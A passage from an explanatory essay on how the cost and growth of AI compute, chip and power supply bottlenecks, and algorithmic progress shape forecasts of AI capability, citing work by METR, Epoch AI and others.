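If the price of compute stayed flat, developers would reach the slow stages sooner. When compute gets 1.4 times cheaper each year, a tenfold increase over three years takes only about 3.6 times the spending. At a flat price it takes ten times the spending, and developers could have to build a power plant instead of filling an existing data centre.

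The size of the effect is uncertain. Edelman and Ho mostly use a figure of one year per tenfold increase, but elsewhere give eight months and say that four is plausible. Companies might shorten the waits by getting permits before they have the money, or by building as quickly as xAI did with Colossus. Investors might also be able to judge a project before it is finished if better tests could predict what a larger model would earn. But the estimate may leave out bottlenecks, such as the time needed to train enough workers.

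So far, investors have not waited as long as the argument assumes. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Companies such as Google are also paying deposits on turbines well in advance. Investors who commit several years ahead avoid some of the delay, but they risk paying for capacity that nobody needs.

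### What slower compute growth does to capabilities

The research organisation METR measures the length of a software task by how long it takes people. An AI agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how slower compute growth would affect this trend.

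Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on training compute and on how efficiently algorithms use it:

*growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)*

Algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, which also need compute:

*growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experimental compute*

γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises 1%, λ is the benefit of more experiments and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The growth rates are continuous, as in the formula for the chip stock. If developers increase both kinds of compute at the same rate, the horizon's growth is proportional to compute growth. Halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of the time horizon.

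In OpenAI's past data, compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. If that relationship held, the horizon would double whenever compute did. Each doubling would take about 18 months if compute grew 1.6-fold a year, two years and eight months at 1.3-fold, and more than seven years at 1.1-fold.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with the same methods, so the differences between them come mainly from compute. A common slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each family and test, and 95% after a correction for how well each model's size matched its training data. The results covered about four orders of magnitude of compute, but they came from only two families, and the gains seemed to shrink slightly for the largest models.

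Under OpenAI's spending plans from September 2025, compute would grow more slowly after about 2028. This slowdown would move the projected date at which AI completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. If the gains from compute shrink at larger scales, the delays would be longer, and AI would reach a one-week time horizon seven years late instead of two.

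The plans behind these dates are more than a year old, so the relationship is more useful than the dates. The forecast also assumes that compute keeps getting cheaper every year. If its price stayed flat, the same spending plans would produce longer delays.

Slower compute growth might take years to noticeably slow AI progress. Another reader of Nesov's post guessed that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow by half, because the companies would still be learning how to use the compute they had. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, the reader expected a clear slowdown in AI only around 2031 or 2032.

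### Can algorithms improve without more compute?

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that if companies cut their investment, progress would depend more on better algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress would slow along with compute, so this would be a weak safeguard. Other forecasts treat algorithmic progress and compute growth as separate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better hardware, larger investments and more efficient algorithms to get growth of about tenfold a year in effective compute, which is the amount of computation older algorithms would need for the same result. If the three factors were independent and hardware contributed 1.4-fold, effective compute would still grow about sevenfold a year without hardware improvements.

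These views differ widely. The table uses the slope of 6.5 index points and assumes that training compute has grown 4.1-fold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year.

| Compute growth per year | Yearly gain from compute, in index points | Total if algorithms keep improving threefold | Total if algorithmic progress slows in proportion |
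|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | 9.2 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 1.6-fold | 3.1 | 10.2 | 5.4 |
| 1.3-fold | 1.7 | 8.8 | 3.0 |
| 1.1-fold | 0.6 | 7.8 | 1.1 |

If compute grew only 1.3-fold a year, AI would still progress at more than half its former pace, provided algorithms kept improving at the old rate. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute growth, AI would progress at less than a fifth of its former pace.

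There is some evidence that algorithmic progress has depended on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and others that better algorithms for the first stage of training saved 2.5-fold more compute each year at frontier scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. So some of the best inventions may help little unless a developer has enough compute to use them. In an extreme version of this idea, capability depends on

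*the smaller of A and T × T*

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. (The comparison comes first, and the result is multiplied by T.) Once A has caught up with T, better algorithms add nothing until compute grows again.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation, which is that researchers may have invented methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If they knew that compute would stay scarce, they would have reason to look for methods that work well with less of it, as university laboratories already do. A stall in compute growth would then slow them less than the historical pattern suggests.

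AI could also do more of the research itself. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this by assuming that only compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress. When they add human researchers to the model, halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%. But the number of human researchers can't grow as quickly as the number of AI systems.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how useful AI would have to be for progress to speed up by itself, without more people or compute. Each additional point on the capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. That works out to about 9% per point over the 16 points gained since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the survey figure is an overestimate. But the effect is growing, so they don't rule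 out that AI will pass the threshold soon.

AI agents that do research need compute too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. More agents don't always help. When METR paid for agents to speed up the training of a small language model, the agents found improvements cheaply at first but gained little more after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% of added speed. During a stall, developers would have to decide how to divide their limited compute between research agents and the experiments those agents proposed.

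### Could AI pay for its own growth?

All these slowdowns are based on the assumption that spending eventually stops growing quickly. It could keep growing if better AI earned enough money to buy the compute for the next improvement, a loop that Cunningham and colleagues include in their model. The loop can sustain accelerating growth on its own if raising training compute and data by 1% ultimately raises the money available for them by more than 1%. If the money rises by less, the loop still helps, but each round of investment brings a smaller increase than the last.

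According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that in May 2026 demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

These figures don't show that the loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI developers still pay for much of their compute with money from investors, who are betting on future revenue. Better algorithms and products have also raised revenue, so compute explains only part of the growth. And once AI spending reaches several percent of world output, it can keep multiplying only if the world economy grows much faster. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that the paper cites, nine in ten reported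 that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

Some economic models produce much faster growth. In *GATE* (2025), investment in AI increases effective compute, which increases the share of work that AI can do, and the resulting growth feeds back into investment. The model implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result that Edelman and Ho call dubious. They note that it largely leaves out the time needed to build data centres and fabs one step after another.

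### Robots that build fabs

AI might also shorten those building times, which would matter most during a stall. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar of the research group Forethought argued that AI and robots could greatly speed up physical production, including that of more robots.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. Growth would then be limited by how quickly factories, machines and power plants could produce copies of themselves, rather than by a shortage of workers. Governments publish input-output tables that list what each industry buys from every other. Researchers can use these to trace everything needed to make, say, one more machine tool, and calculate how fast the whole system could expand. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses the same kind of table and finds that a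 fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year.

If chip output doubled every year and chips didn't improve, a 2,000-fold increase would take 11 years, compared with 25 years or more at the rate that EUV tools now allow. Doubling every year would be extraordinary growth for an economy, but AI compute has been growing faster.

The calculation is also an average over many industries, and the supply of AI chips depends on a few unusually slow ones. To double every year, the industry would have to overcome all of these delays:

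| Delay | Time today | What automation would have to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Fab building with cleanroom | 2–3 years | Much faster construction that still keeps out dust |
| EUV tool | More than a year from order to delivery | Near-perfect mirrors without years of staff training |
| Installation and yield | Many months | Finding the causes of defects with fewer trial wafers |
| Large gas turbine | 2–5 years | More turbine factories, or enough smaller generators |
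| Grid connection for a new US power plant | 55 months (median in 2023) | Faster technical studies and approvals |

Robots would probably help most with construction, where electricians and other skilled workers are scarce. AI could also speed up grid studies and the search for defects. But neither can by itself make regulators or neighbours agree to a project. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

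EUV tools are the hardest part to scale up. If chipmakers have about 340 at the end of 2026, doubling the number within a year would take another 340, four times as many as ASML plans to make in 2027. Doubling it again the year after would take 680 more. Zeiss and ASML's other suppliers would first have to add buildings, machines and trained staff. Faster tools and fewer EUV steps per chip would reduce these numbers, but robots would have to transform this supply chain before they could increase the supply of compute by much.
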